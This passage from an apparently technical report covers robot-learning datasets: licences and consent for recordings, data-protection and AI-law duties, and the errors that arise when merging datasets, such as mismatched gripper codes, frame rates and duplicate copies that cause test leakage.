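Even the original licence label may not reflect a decision by the uploader. LeRobot's upload function has filled in Apache 2.0 unless the user chose something else. According to PolyU Library's *Creative Common License*, researchers using Hong Kong Polytechnic University's data archive publish under CC BY-NC unless they change the setting. Unlike Apache 2.0, that licence bars commercial use. Two people who want the same terms could therefore end up with different licences because they used different software.

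An older version of the pool, *Community Dataset v1*, has 128 datasets from 55 contributors, and its description has no licence section. Hugging Face pages can also state a licence in a metadata tag, which programs use to filter datasets. Fang and colleagues explain RH20T's two licences in the text of their Hugging Face page, but the site reports that the page's metadata is empty or missing, so a program that searches for non-commercial datasets by tag would miss it.

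Unofficial copies differ in how they treat the original licence terms. For *rh20t_cfg1*, robot-lev converted 4,258 RH20T episodes to the LeRobot format and saved each one's source folder in a separate file. Users need that file to look up which licence applies to an episode. nick-rerun kept DROID's CC BY 4.0 label in the metadata of *droid_sample*. In *DROID 1.0.1*, XinxuanLuM asks users to respect DROID's terms but does not say what they are.

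NVIDIA releases its copy of DROID under a new licence, OpenMDW 1.1, a permissive licence for models and data. It lists itself as the dataset's owner and declares the data ready for commercial use. It asks users to cite the DROID paper but does not mention the original licence, CC BY, which allows people to redistribute the data in another format if they give credit and point to that licence. Unless NVIDIA has a separate agreement with the DROID team, which it may, its page leaves out a notice that CC BY requires. The harm is small here because both licences allow commercial use, but the same omission in a copy of RH20T could lead a firm to train a product on data it is not allowed to use.

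Some licence listings are also wrong. The data vendor Claru's *RH20T Alternative* lists RH20T under Apache 2.0, a licence that would permit commercial use of every scene. Claru's *DROID Alternative* makes the same error for DROID. Both pages advertise Claru's own data, so they are poor sources for a competitor's terms, but a hurried engineer could easily come across one.

Copying a dataset can also remove its access controls. AGIBOT requires users of AgiBot World to request access and accept a community agreement. The creator of an unofficial conversion, *agibotworld v3 ee*, kept the CC BY-NC-SA licence and asks users to request access to the original as well. If people can download the copy without doing so, AGIBOT no longer knows who has its data.

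### Does a trained policy inherit the terms?

Most dataset licences do not mention trained models. Whether the developer had permission to train is a separate issue from whether the finished policy is a copy or adaptation of the data.

The argument that a policy inherits its dataset's licence terms starts from the fact that a developer has to copy the recordings to train on them. If the licence permits copying only for non-commercial purposes, it does not cover a commercial training run, whatever the resulting policy contains. RH20T's explicit ban on commercial models is consistent with this argument. Some licences written for machine learning let users train a model to measure its performance but not keep it for other purposes.

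The opposing argument is that training often needs no permission. EU law lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, unless the owner has opted out. In June 2025 two federal judges in California found, on the facts before them, that training language models on books was fair use. Creative Commons licences do not restrict uses that such exceptions allow, so their non-commercial and share-alike terms would not apply. However, a court might treat a statement like RH20T's as an opt-out.

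Courts also disagree about whether a trained model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025, a Munich court held that a language model that had memorised song lyrics contained copies of them. The same month, the High Court in London held that an image generator was not an infringing copy of its training images, because it did not store them. Both were first-instance rulings, and neither concerned robots.

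Robot policies probably fit the London reasoning better. A VLA outputs movements, so it seems unlikely that anyone could recover the training videos from it. It might closely reproduce a demonstrated movement, especially after fine-tuning on fifty episodes, but copyright hardly protects a gripper's path towards a cup. The reasoning applies less clearly to a model that generates robot videos, since it could reproduce a recognisable kitchen.

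If a policy counted as an adaptation of CC BY-SA data, the share-alike duty would apply only once the developer shared the policy. A firm that runs the policy on its own servers might never share it, but a firm that ships the weights in its robots might have to let customers copy those weights.

Contracts can restrict a policy trained on the data even where copyright does not. AGIBOT can hold users to the agreement they accepted when they requested access, but the agreement would be much harder to enforce against someone who got the data from an unofficial copy and never accepted it. Given this uncertainty, a firm planning a product is safest treating non-commercial terms as applying to the policy.

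### Consent of the people recorded

Operators are the easiest people to ask for consent, because they know they are taking part. RoboCrowd's visitors completed a form before their first session. Fang and colleagues warn on RH20T's download page that the recordings may include volunteers' faces and voices. Each robot had eight to ten cameras around it and two microphones, and the team also filmed people doing the same tasks by hand.

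Fang and colleagues ask users to avoid inspecting or sharing sensitive content and to use the dataset only for training models. These requests are hard to reconcile with the licences, which allow redistribution and many other uses. They also make auditing awkward, because checking an episode's label requires watching the episode.

European data protection authorities generally doubt that employees can freely consent to their employer processing their data, because refusing may have consequences. An employer in the EU would therefore usually need another legal ground for recording its operators, and would still have to tell them what happens to the recordings.

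Freelance workers who film their own homes may have even less say. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* relays a report by the news site Rest of World about Gao Bo, who filmed household chores for six hours a day at 20 yuan an hour. It also cites the newsletter ChinaTalk, which reported that buyers' exclusive rights may prevent vendors from selling tailored footage to anyone else. Exclusive rights limit how far the footage spreads, which may protect the worker a little, but they also give control of the recordings to a buyer the worker may never have dealt with.

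A head-mounted camera worn by a worker at home films anyone who enters the kitchen, including household members who have not signed the worker's contract. It also films personal items such as letters and medicine. Blurring faces would leave these items visible, and a distinctive room can be enough to identify its occupants.

Bystanders usually have no chance to consent to being recorded, so collectors try to hide them afterwards. Takanami and colleagues ran person-detection software on every video from AIRoA's robots and released a blurred version of each video in which the software's confidence passed a set threshold. They blurred 8.6% of the videos, or about 200,000 if "video" means one camera's recording of one episode.

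The 8.6% does not show how well the method works, because Takanami and colleagues do not report the threshold or how many people the software missed. People who are partly hidden or reflected in a window are harder to detect. Checking a few thousand unblurred videos by hand would give a useful estimate of how many people the software missed. Takanami and colleagues describe the blurring as a step in preparing the public release, so it is unclear whether the policy they published was trained on blurred or unblurred images.

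Another option is to leave out the images. OpenPack, a dataset of packing work, offers its sensor data without colour video under CC BY-NC-SA. The version with video has a different licence for privacy and ethical reasons. The version without video could not be used to train a robot policy that works from camera images, but it could be used to study the timing of movements.

### Withdrawing data after a merge

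A contributor who changes their mind has different rights under copyright and privacy law. Creative Commons and Apache licences are irrevocable, so a hobbyist can stop distributing a dataset but cannot withdraw permission from people who already have a copy. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can withdraw consent at any time. This does not make earlier use unlawful, but the organisation responsible generally has to delete the personal data if it has no other legal ground for keeping it. It must also pass the request on to anyone it shared the data with, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Researchers are exempt from deleting the data if doing so would seriously impair their work.

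Suppose a hobbyist's flatmate appears in an uploaded video and objects. The hobbyist can delete the dataset from their own account, but the copy in the LeRobot pool remains. The pool's maintainers could find that copy through the account name and remove it from the current version, but they would also have to purge it from the repository's history. People downloaded the pool 4,818 times in one month, and removing the dataset from the pool would not remove it from those downloaded copies.

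The flatmate would have more trouble with an upload from a shared account. One of the pool's largest contributors, with 31 datasets, is "LeRobot-worldwide-hackathon", an account named after an event that does not identify any of the people who took part.

Neither the LeRobot pool's page nor AIRoA's technical report describes a procedure for withdrawing data, and RH20T's download page offers only an email address for questions. To carry out a withdrawal, a maintainer needs identifiers that show which episodes to remove. XinxuanLuM's copy of DROID includes a file that links each new episode number to the old one, so its maintainer could act on a withdrawal request made to the DROID team. NVIDIA's copy has no such link, and AIRoA MoMa 5k lists no operator field that could be used to find an operator's episodes.

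Deleting episodes does not change a policy that has already learned from them. The European Data Protection Board decided in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. National data protection authorities have to judge each case by how easily someone could extract the data. If a developer used the data unlawfully, the authorities can order the developer to delete the dataset or even the model. Personal data is probably hard to extract from a policy that outputs only movements, so authorities seem more likely to order the deletion of the recordings than of the policy.

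### Duties to document training data in December 2026

Most of the laws in the table below regulate the finished product or model, and none specifically targets robot demonstrations. The publisher of a dataset therefore has few direct duties, but a firm that trains on the dataset may need information that the publisher never recorded.

| Rule | Applies from | Does it reach robot datasets? |
|---|---|---|
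| EU AI Act, Article 10 | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Only through a robot system that counts as high-risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Only through a general-purpose model |
| GDPR | 25 May 2018 | Yes, if the recordings can identify a person |
| EU Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Indirectly, through safety functions |
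| California's AB 2013 | 1 January 2026 | Probably not for policies that output only movements |
| Chinese standards for embodied AI | Varies by standard | Mostly as voluntary guidance |

Article 10 of the AI Act sets rules for the data used to develop high-risk systems. Providers must examine where the data came from, how people collected and labelled it, and what gaps and biases it has. The data must be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. A firm that trained on pooled data with unknown operators and unverified labels would struggle to show that it met these requirements.

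The high-risk rules should have started to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reported the Council's final approval in late June. Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the amendment moved the dates but left the data duties for the listed uses unchanged. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) considers the changes mostly cosmetic and thinks the EU has only gained time. The extra time could still be valuable to robot developers, because they cannot reconstruct an operator's identity or consent years after a recording.

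Article 10 of the EU AI Act applies only to high-risk systems, so it would not cover many robots. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes areas such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure, but not folding laundry. Under the 2024 text, a robot could also count as high-risk if the product needed an outside safety assessment and the AI was either a safety component or the product itself. A policy that moves an arm while a conventional controller handles emergency stops might not meet that test. Negotiators argued over how the Act should apply to machinery when they amended it, so robot makers should check the amended text before relying on the 2024 test.

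Article 53 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Their providers must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content that names large public datasets. Providers of open-source models must also publish this summary. The EU's AI Office gained its powers to enforce these duties in August 2026 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*).

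It is doubtful whether a VLA is a general-purpose model in this sense. The criteria in the Commission's 2025 guidelines are training with more than 10²³ operations and the ability to generate language, images or video. A policy that outputs only joint commands would not meet the second criterion, however many tasks it can do. The vision-language model inside a VLA may well qualify, but then the duty falls mainly on the company that trained that model, whose summary would not cover robot demonstrations that someone else added later.

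The GDPR is the law that applies most directly to robot datasets. It covers faces and voices, and also data recorded under an operator's number if somebody holds the list that matches numbers to names. The organisation in charge of the data must keep records of its processing, tell people what it does with their data and be able to show a legal ground. None of these duties requires it to publish a description of the dataset. A hobbyist who publishes a video to the whole internet cannot rely on the exemption for household activities.

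The Machinery Regulation will replace an older directive in January 2027. If a machine uses sensor data to control safety-related operations, its maker's technical file will have to describe, where appropriate, the data and testing used to develop the machine. Authorities can request this file, but the maker doesn't have to publish it. A machine will also need an outside assessment if machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function. A policy that stops learning before the robot leaves the factory may not count as self-evolving.

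California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training datasets. Developers must name the sources or owners and state whether they bought or licensed the data and whether it includes personal information. The law defines generative AI as AI that generates synthetic content, such as text, images, video and audio. Robot movements are not among these examples, but the list is open-ended. A company that trains a video generator on teleoperation recordings and offers it to Californians would have to include the recordings in its summary.

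Legal duties are hardest to determine in China. Mandatory national standards there carry the prefix GB. Recommended standards carry GB/T and bind a firm only if a law or contract refers to them. A national committee for humanoid robots and embodied AI published a standards framework in early 2026, but this is mainly a plan for standards and does not oblige anyone to document a dataset. China's rules on training data for generative AI concern services that offer content such as text, images, audio or video to the public, so they fit robot control policies poorly. The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, covers identifiable people in recordings and lets them withdraw their consent.

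## How datasets are merged and what goes wrong

Merging robot datasets means converting them so that a program can train on them as one dataset. A developer who wants to combine BridgeData V2, recorded on a WidowX arm at five steps per second, with a hobbyist's recordings of an SO-100, an arm that costs about €225 to build, has several things to do. They have to convert the files, align the timing, match the cameras, put the actions in one convention, normalise them and decide how often to sample from each dataset. Some mistakes in this process crash the program, but others produce valid numbers with the wrong meaning, and the policy learns from them without any warning.

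### File formats

Robots that run on ROS, a widely used set of robot software, save recordings as "bags", which hold a separate stream of messages for each sensor. RLDS, the format of Open X-Embodiment, stores an episode as a sequence of steps, each with an observation and an action. LeRobot keeps numbers in tables, images in video files and descriptions in separate metadata files. Cadene, Alibert and colleagues (2026), in *LeRobot*, argue that this variety of formats makes datasets harder to combine. By September 2025, contributors had shared more than 16,000 datasets in the LeRobot format. But a common format only standardizes how values are stored, so the same number can still represent different things in two datasets.

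A conversion can also remove the information needed to interpret a value. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, lists a true-or-false action field called "open_gripper" in the Open X-Embodiment copy of BridgeData. Another version of the catalogue page describes the action as seven unnamed numbers, so a user has to find out elsewhere which number controls the gripper and whether 1 means open. Both pages give the version as 0.1.0 and the size as 28,935 episodes, so a user cannot tell from the version number which layout they have.

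The Hugging Face account mbodiai made a different mistake in another copy of the same data. Its *OpenX-Embodiment Datasets* replaces each relative movement with a target position by adding the movement to the arm's current position. This works for the arm. In one step, for example, 0.298 metres plus a movement of −0.019 metres correctly gives a target of 0.279 metres. But the script also wrongly added the gripper's state to the gripper's command. If 1 means open in both, an open gripper that should stay open gets the value 2. The dataset's card warns users about this bug, but the warning is lost if someone copies the data without the card.

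Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *All Robots in One*, tried to convert all of Open X-Embodiment, which then had 72 datasets with over 2.4 million episodes, to their own format, ARIO. Some data was missing, and the documentation was sometimes too unclear to establish what a value meant. The team dropped ten datasets that lacked gripper and joint information or were poorly documented, which left 62. They do not name the ten in their account of the conversion.

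Wang and colleagues were more lenient with RH20T. They excluded only episodes without any task description, although some of the dataset's episodes had no camera feed or no joint data, and converted 12,719 episodes. RH20T's own team reports far more, at 110,000 recordings. The larger figure may count every camera separately, since 12,719 episodes with eight to ten cameras each would give 102,000 to 127,000 recordings. An auditor would need to know what each figure counts to make much use of it.

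### Clocks and frame rates

The developer's two datasets have different step rates. Ten steps cover two seconds in BridgeData but only a third of a second in an SO-100 recording at 30 steps per second. A gripper moving at 10 centimetres per second therefore covers 2 centimetres per step in BridgeData and 0.33 centimetres in the SO-100 recording. If the developer joins the tables without adjusting for this, the policy trains on similar scenes paired with movements of very different sizes. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), which compares models on BridgeData and on simulated data, reports each model's lookahead in that dataset's own steps and does not treat steps from different datasets as equal amounts of time.

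To reduce the SO-100 data to five steps per second, the developer could keep every sixth step if the actions are target positions. If they are relative movements, the developer has to add up each group of six. Keeping only one from each group would shorten every movement to about a sixth of its length, and the resulting trajectory would still look smooth and plausible.

Playing the converted actions back on the robot would expose this error at once. In *OpenVLA*, Kim, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) present an open-source VLA trained on 970,000 demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment. On its code page, they advise users whose robots run at a high frequency to reduce the actions to five steps per second, then check by replay that the robot can still do the task. This is good advice for someone with one robot and a hundred demonstrations, but someone who merges 60 datasets is unlikely to own the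 robots needed to follow it.

Images and actions can also fall out of sync within a single dataset. The software behind the LeRobot community pool looks for a video frame within 0.0001 seconds of each requested time, but a sample error message in *Lerobot Community Datasets v3* shows a gap of 2.07 seconds. The maintainers let the software use the nearest frame instead and describe the effect as a "minor temporal inconsistency". At 30 frames per second, 2.07 seconds is 62 frames, long enough for a gripper to close on an object and lift it. The dataset card does not include a count of episodes with gaps of this size.

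AIRoA kept more of the original timing. Its robots measure force 100 times per second, and the released data has ten steps per second, each with the last 100 readings. In 4,608 episodes the robots stored only one reading per step, so the conversion software repeated it to fill the 100 places. Takanami and colleagues disclose this. Otherwise, a user would conclude that the force had stayed constant for a full second.

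### Camera names

In hobbyist datasets, a camera's name often describes the device it was plugged into. Hugging Face's *LeRobot Community Datasets* (2025) gives the example of "images.laptop", which is sometimes a view from beside the robot and sometimes from its wrist. A program that matches cameras by name would put both into the same input, even though the whole scene shifts with the gripper in the wrist view and only the arm moves in the side view. A policy could still train on the mixture, but it would have to infer the viewpoint from each image. Hugging Face recommends naming cameras by position, such as "images.top", and suggests that vision models could sort the existing views.

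Datasets also have different numbers of cameras. *Octo* (2024), which presents another open-source policy trained on Open X-Embodiment, describes replacing a missing camera's images with zeros, in effect a black picture. From the picture alone, a later user could not tell whether the robot lacked that camera, the camera failed or somebody lost the video. TensorFlow's second description of BridgeData includes a simple remedy, a true-or-false field for each of four cameras showing whether the episode has that view.

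### Bringing actions to one convention

Even experienced users describe BridgeData's actions differently. Six of the seven numbers in each action control the arm's movement. *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026) calls them velocity commands, while *PoLAR* (2026) calls them changes in position and rotation. At five steps per second, a value of 0.02 would mean a movement of 2 centimetres per step if it is a change in position, but only 4 millimetres per step if it is a velocity of 2 centimetres per second. The direction of movement also depends on the frame of reference, because "forward" relative to the table differs from "forward" relative to a tilted gripper. *PoLAR* specifies the world frame, but mbodiai's copy lists the reference frame as "unspecified".

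The SO-100 recordings store joint angles, so the developer needs the arm's exact geometry to calculate how its gripper moved. Kim and colleagues avoided this calculation by using only datasets that already described the movement of a single arm's gripper. Takanami and colleagues spared their users the calculation by releasing several versions of each action, including the absolute target and the change from the current state.

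The gripper command is the easiest value to get wrong, because its two common codings both look normal. Octo's developers converted all their datasets so that 1 means open and 0 means closed. Jetson AI Lab's guide to running OpenVLA gives 0 as open and 1 as closed. The two models may differ, or the guide may have the values reversed.

Suppose dataset A codes an open gripper as 0 and dataset B codes it as 1, and nobody converts either. The scenes look alike, so the policy cannot tell the robots apart. Let $p$ be the share of training examples that come from B. When the right action is to open the gripper, the average squared loss for a prediction $g$ is

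$$L(g)=(1-p)(g-0)^2+p(g-1)^2$$

The derivative is $2(g-p)$, so the loss is smallest at $g=p$. If each dataset supplies half of the examples, the policy learns to output 0.5. When the right action is to close the gripper, the codes are reversed and the best prediction is $1-p$, which is also 0.5. The policy therefore gives the same command whether it should grasp or let go. Training favors this output because its loss is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for always following one of the two conventions.

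Unequal shares lead to a different failure. If B supplies 70% of the examples, the policy outputs 0.7 for open and 0.3 for closed. A controller that rounds this output to 0 or 1 works correctly on B's robot but opens A's gripper when it should close. Testing only on B's robot would not reveal the error.

When the two gripper conventions are equally common in the merged data, a model that can keep conflicting behaviours separate, such as SmolVLA, would choose 0 about half the time and 1 the other half, so it could still drop a cup it is holding. A policy that recognises the robot from the images could learn both conventions, but it could still use the wrong one on a new robot. The developer can prevent these errors by checking a few episodes from each dataset to see whether the command rises or falls when the fingers close.

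*Octo* includes a test that roughly indicates how much averaging hurts performance. A version trained with squared loss succeeded in 35% of 40 trials on a WidowX arm. The standard small version, which generates its actions from noise as SmolVLA does, succeeded in 83%. Because the team had already aligned the gripper codes, the gap must come from other inconsistencies in the data or from other advantages of generating actions from noise.

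### Normalising the actions

Movements differ in size between robots, so developers rescale them to a common range before training. For OpenVLA, Kim and colleagues divided each action dimension into 256 equal bins between its 1st and 99th percentiles. The earlier model RT-2 used the smallest and largest values instead, which makes the bins sensitive to a single faulty reading. If an arm normally moves up to 2 centimetres either way per step, the bins would be about 0.16 millimetres wide. One false reading of a metre would widen them to about 4 millimetres, leaving only about ten bins for normal movements. However, when percentiles set the range, rare but deliberate large movements fall outside it.

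Rescaling does not correct a reversed gripper coding, since both codings already run from 0 to 1. It also requires anyone who runs the policy to undo the scaling with the right dataset's statistics. In OpenVLA's sample code, the user selects those statistics by entering the dataset name "bridge_orig". With another dataset's name, the same prediction could become a larger or smaller movement, probably without triggering an error.

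### Choosing the mixture weights

The last decision is how often training draws on each dataset. Octo's developers made it largely by judgement. They removed unsuitable datasets from Open X-Embodiment, such as those that were too repetitive or specialised. They then sorted the remaining 25 into more and less diverse groups, doubled the weight of the more diverse datasets, and reduced the weight of a few with many repetitive episodes. They report that the resulting mix worked well but call for a more thorough analysis.

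Kim and colleagues reused these weights with some additions. BridgeData made up 13.3% of OpenVLA's mixture, although its roughly 60,000 trajectories are only about 6% of the total. A higher weight also gives a dataset's errors more influence. In the gripper example, $p$ is the share after weighting, so doubling one dataset's weight could change which robot works.

DROID initially made up 10% of OpenVLA's training mixture, but the model remained poor at predicting DROID's actions. The team removed the dataset for the last third of training and suggested that its diversity might require a larger model or a higher weight. They may be right, but misaligned clocks or a misunderstood action format would also make actions hard to predict, and we can't tell which is the cause from accuracy alone.

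Developers can also compute the weights with a method that originated in language-model training. They first train a reference policy on a fixed mixture. They then train a second policy and keep raising the weight of whichever datasets it predicts worst compared with the reference. With $L_k$ as the loss on dataset $k$ and $\alpha_k$ as its weight, the aim is

$$\min_\theta \max_\alpha \sum_k \alpha_k\left[L_k(\theta)-L_k(\theta_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

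Subtracting the reference loss keeps the method from favouring a dataset merely because its actions are noisy, but it would not resolve the gripper conflict. If the weights moved towards B, predictions for A would become worse than the reference, and the method would push the weights back. The final mixture would have the same shares of A and B as the reference mixture, and so the same bad compromise.

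Merging usually improves performance despite these problems. In *Octo*, the small model succeeded in 83% of trials when trained on the 25 datasets, 60% with an older mix of 11, and 43% with BridgeData alone. Kim and colleagues found that a model trained only on BridgeData scored 30 percentage points below the full OpenVLA on eight tasks. The faults still lower performance, but a more careful merge could probably recover the loss.

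### Two faults in pooled BridgeData

Kim and colleagues found during development that the original BridgeData V2 contained many all-zero actions, including the first action of every demonstration. The first step in mbodiai's copy fits this description, with a sideways movement of less than a billionth of a metre. According to *Lost in Reconstruction*, a typical episode lasts about 37 steps, so one idle step at the start makes up less than 3% of the data. But every run begins in the situation where that step occurs. A policy that has learned to do nothing there leaves the scene unchanged, receives nearly the same image again and can stay idle indefinitely.

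An early version of OpenVLA often predicted zeros and froze. Removing the first step of each demonstration stopped the freezing in most cases. Deleting every motionless step would have been riskier, because operators sometimes hold still on purpose, for example while something pours.

RT-2-X, a closed model from Google DeepMind, had been trained without this correction and also often froze. Kim and colleagues could not retrain it, so they always used its second most likely action, as RT-2-X's developers had done when testing it on BridgeData tasks. Using the second choice only when the first was all zeros worked less well, possibly because the extra query interrupted the movement. The published RT-2-X scores on these tasks therefore depend on a workaround for a data fault that readers would learn about only from an appendix.

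OpenVLA clearly outperformed RT-2-X on the BridgeData tasks, and Kim and colleagues attribute part of its lead to cleaner data. It is hard to say how much the cleaner data helped, because OpenVLA also trained on 970,000 trajectories, compared with 350,000 for RT-2-X, and used a different system for processing images.

The second fault is an outdated copy. OpenVLA's code page warns that the BridgeData version in Open X-Embodiment was out of date as of 20 December 2023, and tells users to download the data from the original project. *BridgeData V2* (Walke, Black and colleagues, 2023) reports 53,896 trajectories, while TensorFlow's catalogue lists 28,935 for the pooled copy. Someone who trains on "BridgeData from Open X-Embodiment" may therefore get little more than half of the full dataset. The code page does not report how much this affects a policy.

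NVIDIA's version has 9,681 fewer episodes than the original project, and NVIDIA doesn't explain why on its dataset card. For another copy, *BridgeV2*, Gaugou converted only the archive of human demonstrations and left out a second archive of scripted movements, which resulted in 50,418 episodes. NVIDIA's copy has 50,415, so it probably lacks the scripted movements too.

The full pool has also changed while keeping the same name. *Open X-Embodiment* describes over 1 million trajectories, *Octo* describes about 1.5 million, and Kim and colleagues describe more than 2 million. A few months later, Wang and colleagues counted 2.4 million. If a paper names only Open X-Embodiment as its data source, readers have to guess which version it used.

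### Cleaning the LeRobot community pool

The maintainers of the LeRobot community pool started version 3 with 851 datasets and finished with 791. Their card describes what they found in more detail than most:

| Problem | Effect on training | What the maintainers did | Datasets removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing video files | Crash when the program reached an affected episode | Removed the datasets | About 15 to 20 |
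| Incompatible data types | Random crashes | Removed the datasets and made the loading code more tolerant | About 10 to 15 |
| Different numbers of cameras | Thousands of errors | Set a limit of three images per step | None listed |
| No video frame at the requested time | Training continued | Used the nearest frame | None listed |
| Failed format conversion | Not described | Repaired and reprocessed 16 datasets | None |
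| Different frame rates | Not described | Kept the datasets | None |

The listed removals add up to between 25 and 35 datasets, but 60 are missing. The maintainers say they repaired the 16 failed conversions, and even if all 16 had been removed, between 9 and 19 datasets would still be unaccounted for. The card does not name the removed datasets, so a contributor whose recordings have disappeared cannot learn why, and an auditor cannot check whether the removals were justified.

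The card's instructions make it hard to tell which version of the data a user has. The download command fetches "community_dataset_v1", the older pool of 128 datasets, but the later code refers to folders called "community_dataset_v3" and "community_dataset_v3_clean". A user who corrects the folder name to get the code running could train on version 1 and mistakenly report version 3. A checksum, which is a fingerprint computed from the files, would reveal the mix-up, but the card does not provide one.

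Nearly all the problems in the table were found because they stopped the software or triggered an error message. A reversed gripper or a swapped camera does neither, so this kind of cleaning would miss them. Hugging Face had warned in 2025 that community datasets used different action formats even for the same robot, and that contributors had deleted episode files by hand without renumbering the rest. It also found missing and vague instructions, though these are more a labelling problem than a merging one.

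The pool's robot names also need merging. The card lists "so100" (248 datasets) and "so100_follower" (121) as separate entries among its 46 robot types, and it splits the newer SO-101 the same way. Each pair is probably one arm under two names, since "follower" is the usual word for the arm that copies the operator's movements. If so, the pool is less varied than it appears, because two closely related arms supply 575 of the 791 datasets. Before combining the names, a developer should check that the joint values use the same units and zero positions.

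### Keeping a way back to the recordings

AIRoA's conversion software, rebake, makes mistakes of this kind easier to undo. It reads each ROS bag once and turns it into an intermediate record of tables and video, which engineers can search like a database and check before packaging anything. They can then produce several LeRobot datasets from the same record, with different frame rates, filters or fields. If somebody later discovers a reversed gripper, AIRoA can correct the conversion and rebuild the dataset instead of patching a finished copy.

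The software first checks that the sensors kept delivering data and that the robot moved, then cuts the session into episodes. Next it looks for missing success labels, unusual durations and suspicious signals, first for the whole task and then for each step. Finally, people inspect a random sample. Each uploaded batch becomes a separate dataset with its own version tag, so AIRoA can leave out a bad batch without rebuilding the others.

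For a new robot, engineers write a configuration file that maps ROS streams to dataset fields. If the mapping contains a mistake, another person can find it in that one file. Takanami and colleagues released rebake and archived the older program that produced their published datasets.

Outsiders still cannot repeat AIRoA's conversion because AIRoA has not released the raw recordings. rebake also does little for the developer with BridgeData and the SO-100 recordings, who starts from finished datasets rather than ROS bags. That developer can save the original files, the conversion script and a list linking each new episode to its source, but cannot recover anything an earlier converter discarded.

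## Reuse, duplicate copies and leaked test data

Public robot recordings spread quickly as people convert them, relabel them and add them to larger datasets. Each version gets a new name and new episode numbers, so a developer who combines several of these datasets may unknowingly train on the same recording more than once, or test a model on a recording it was trained on.

### One recording under several names

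*FineVLA* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines 972,247 trajectories from ten open datasets and adds detailed new instructions to a selection of them. Eight of the listed sources have the names of original datasets. The other two, "DROID-RoboInter" and "RH20T-RoboInter", are relabelled versions from *RoboInter* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project in which annotators and software marked the subtasks, objects and gripper positions in existing videos.

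The list gives 152,986 trajectories for DROID, but the LeRobot version that XinxuanLuM started from contains only 95,658 episodes. The list's count is higher because RoboInter counts camera views, as its episode names show. A name such as "3072_exterior_image_1_left" combines a recording number with one of DROID's two outside cameras, so a recording can appear as two episodes with identical robot movements. If all 152,986 come from DROID, at least 57,328 recordings must appear twice.

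RH20T's count is inflated even more. Khazatsky and colleagues confirm that its figure of 110,000 comes from counting each camera separately, and put the number of distinct recordings at about 13,000. FineVLA lists 82,894 RH20T trajectories, an average of more than six per distinct recording.

Users can also get a DROID recording from a pooled dataset, such as *Open X-Embodiment Dataset (unofficial)*, or from a dataset built on RoboInter's version of DROID, such as *DROID Cross-View Segmentation (private preview)*. The table lists some of the forms a recording can take.

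| Version | Size | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| DROID in LeRobot format | 95,658 episodes | Video at 320 × 180 pixels, 15 steps per second |
| XinxuanLuM's copy | 72,112 episodes | Same robot data, larger video, new episode numbers |
| RoboInter's DROID part | 152,986 camera views | 10 steps per second, relative movements, new instructions |
| FineVLA's selection from DROID | 9,723 trajectories | Descriptions averaging 91 words instead of 8 |
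| *DROID Cross-View Segmentation* | 1,396 usable pairs of views | Images with outlined objects |

RoboInter publishes a file that links its episodes to their source paths, so a careful user can undo the double counting. Milkey and colleagues take the simpler step of marking which of their sources are unofficial copies and naming the official release beside each one.

### Weights, withdrawals and corrections

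Duplicates can unintentionally change the training mixture. If a developer sampled evenly from FineVLA's 972,247 trajectories, DROID would supply 15.7% of the examples and RH20T 8.5%. If each recording were counted once, DROID would have about 76,500 and RH20T about 13,000, and their shares would fall to roughly 9% and 2%. Hu and colleagues trained their robot policies on other datasets from the list, so the double counting inflates their trajectory total but not their robot results.

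Extra camera views can help a policy learn what the same movement looks like from another angle, but they add no new movements. A clumsy grasp in RH20T would count about six times, and so would a wrong label if the annotator had copied it to every view.

Relabelling creates another problem when a pool contains both the original and relabelled data. Suppose RoboInter's annotators corrected an instruction that said "cup" when the robot picked up a bowl. A developer who merged RoboInter's version with the original DROID would train on the same movement with both instructions, so the correction would only partly cancel the error.

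Correcting one copy of a dataset also leaves the other copies unchanged. The official Open X-Embodiment pool contained an outdated version of BridgeData, while the unofficial copy of the pool includes "bridge_orig", the name OpenVLA uses for the newer data.

Withdrawals have the same problem. If the Shanghai team deleted a volunteer's recording from the official release of RH20T, the recording would remain in *rh20t_cfg4*, an unofficial copy of one part of the dataset, in RoboInter, and in anything built on either. *rh20t_cfg4* had 2,479 downloads in one month.

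### What counts as leakage

Evaluation leakage occurs when training data includes information about part of a test, so the score overstates how well a model would do in a new situation. Robotics tests are often live runs, in which the policy controls a robot or simulator from a chosen starting position. Other tests use recordings, such as having a model predict what happens next in a video.

The clearest case of leakage is a test episode that is also in the training data. This could easily happen in RoboInter's split. Li and colleagues set aside 7,246 videos for evaluation to prevent leakage, but each video is one camera's view of a recording, and they do not say whether they kept all views of a recording together. If camera 1 of recording 3072 is in the test set and camera 2 is in the training set, the model has already trained on the movement it is being tested on. Anyone can check for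 this by removing the camera from each episode name and comparing the recording numbers in the two sets.

A test can also use new episodes from the same scenes as the training data. *KineWorld* (2026), which presents a model for predicting robot video, uses a dataset of 50 tasks with 50 episodes each. It uses episodes 0 to 35 of each task for training, 36 to 39 for validation and 40 to 49 for testing. This is a reasonable test for a factory robot that will stay at one table, but it provides little evidence of how well the model would work in a new kitchen.

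LIBERO is the main example of the remaining case, in which no episode appears twice but the test tasks barely differ from the training tasks. Removing duplicates cannot fix this because the problem is in the benchmark's design.

### The ABot-ER audit

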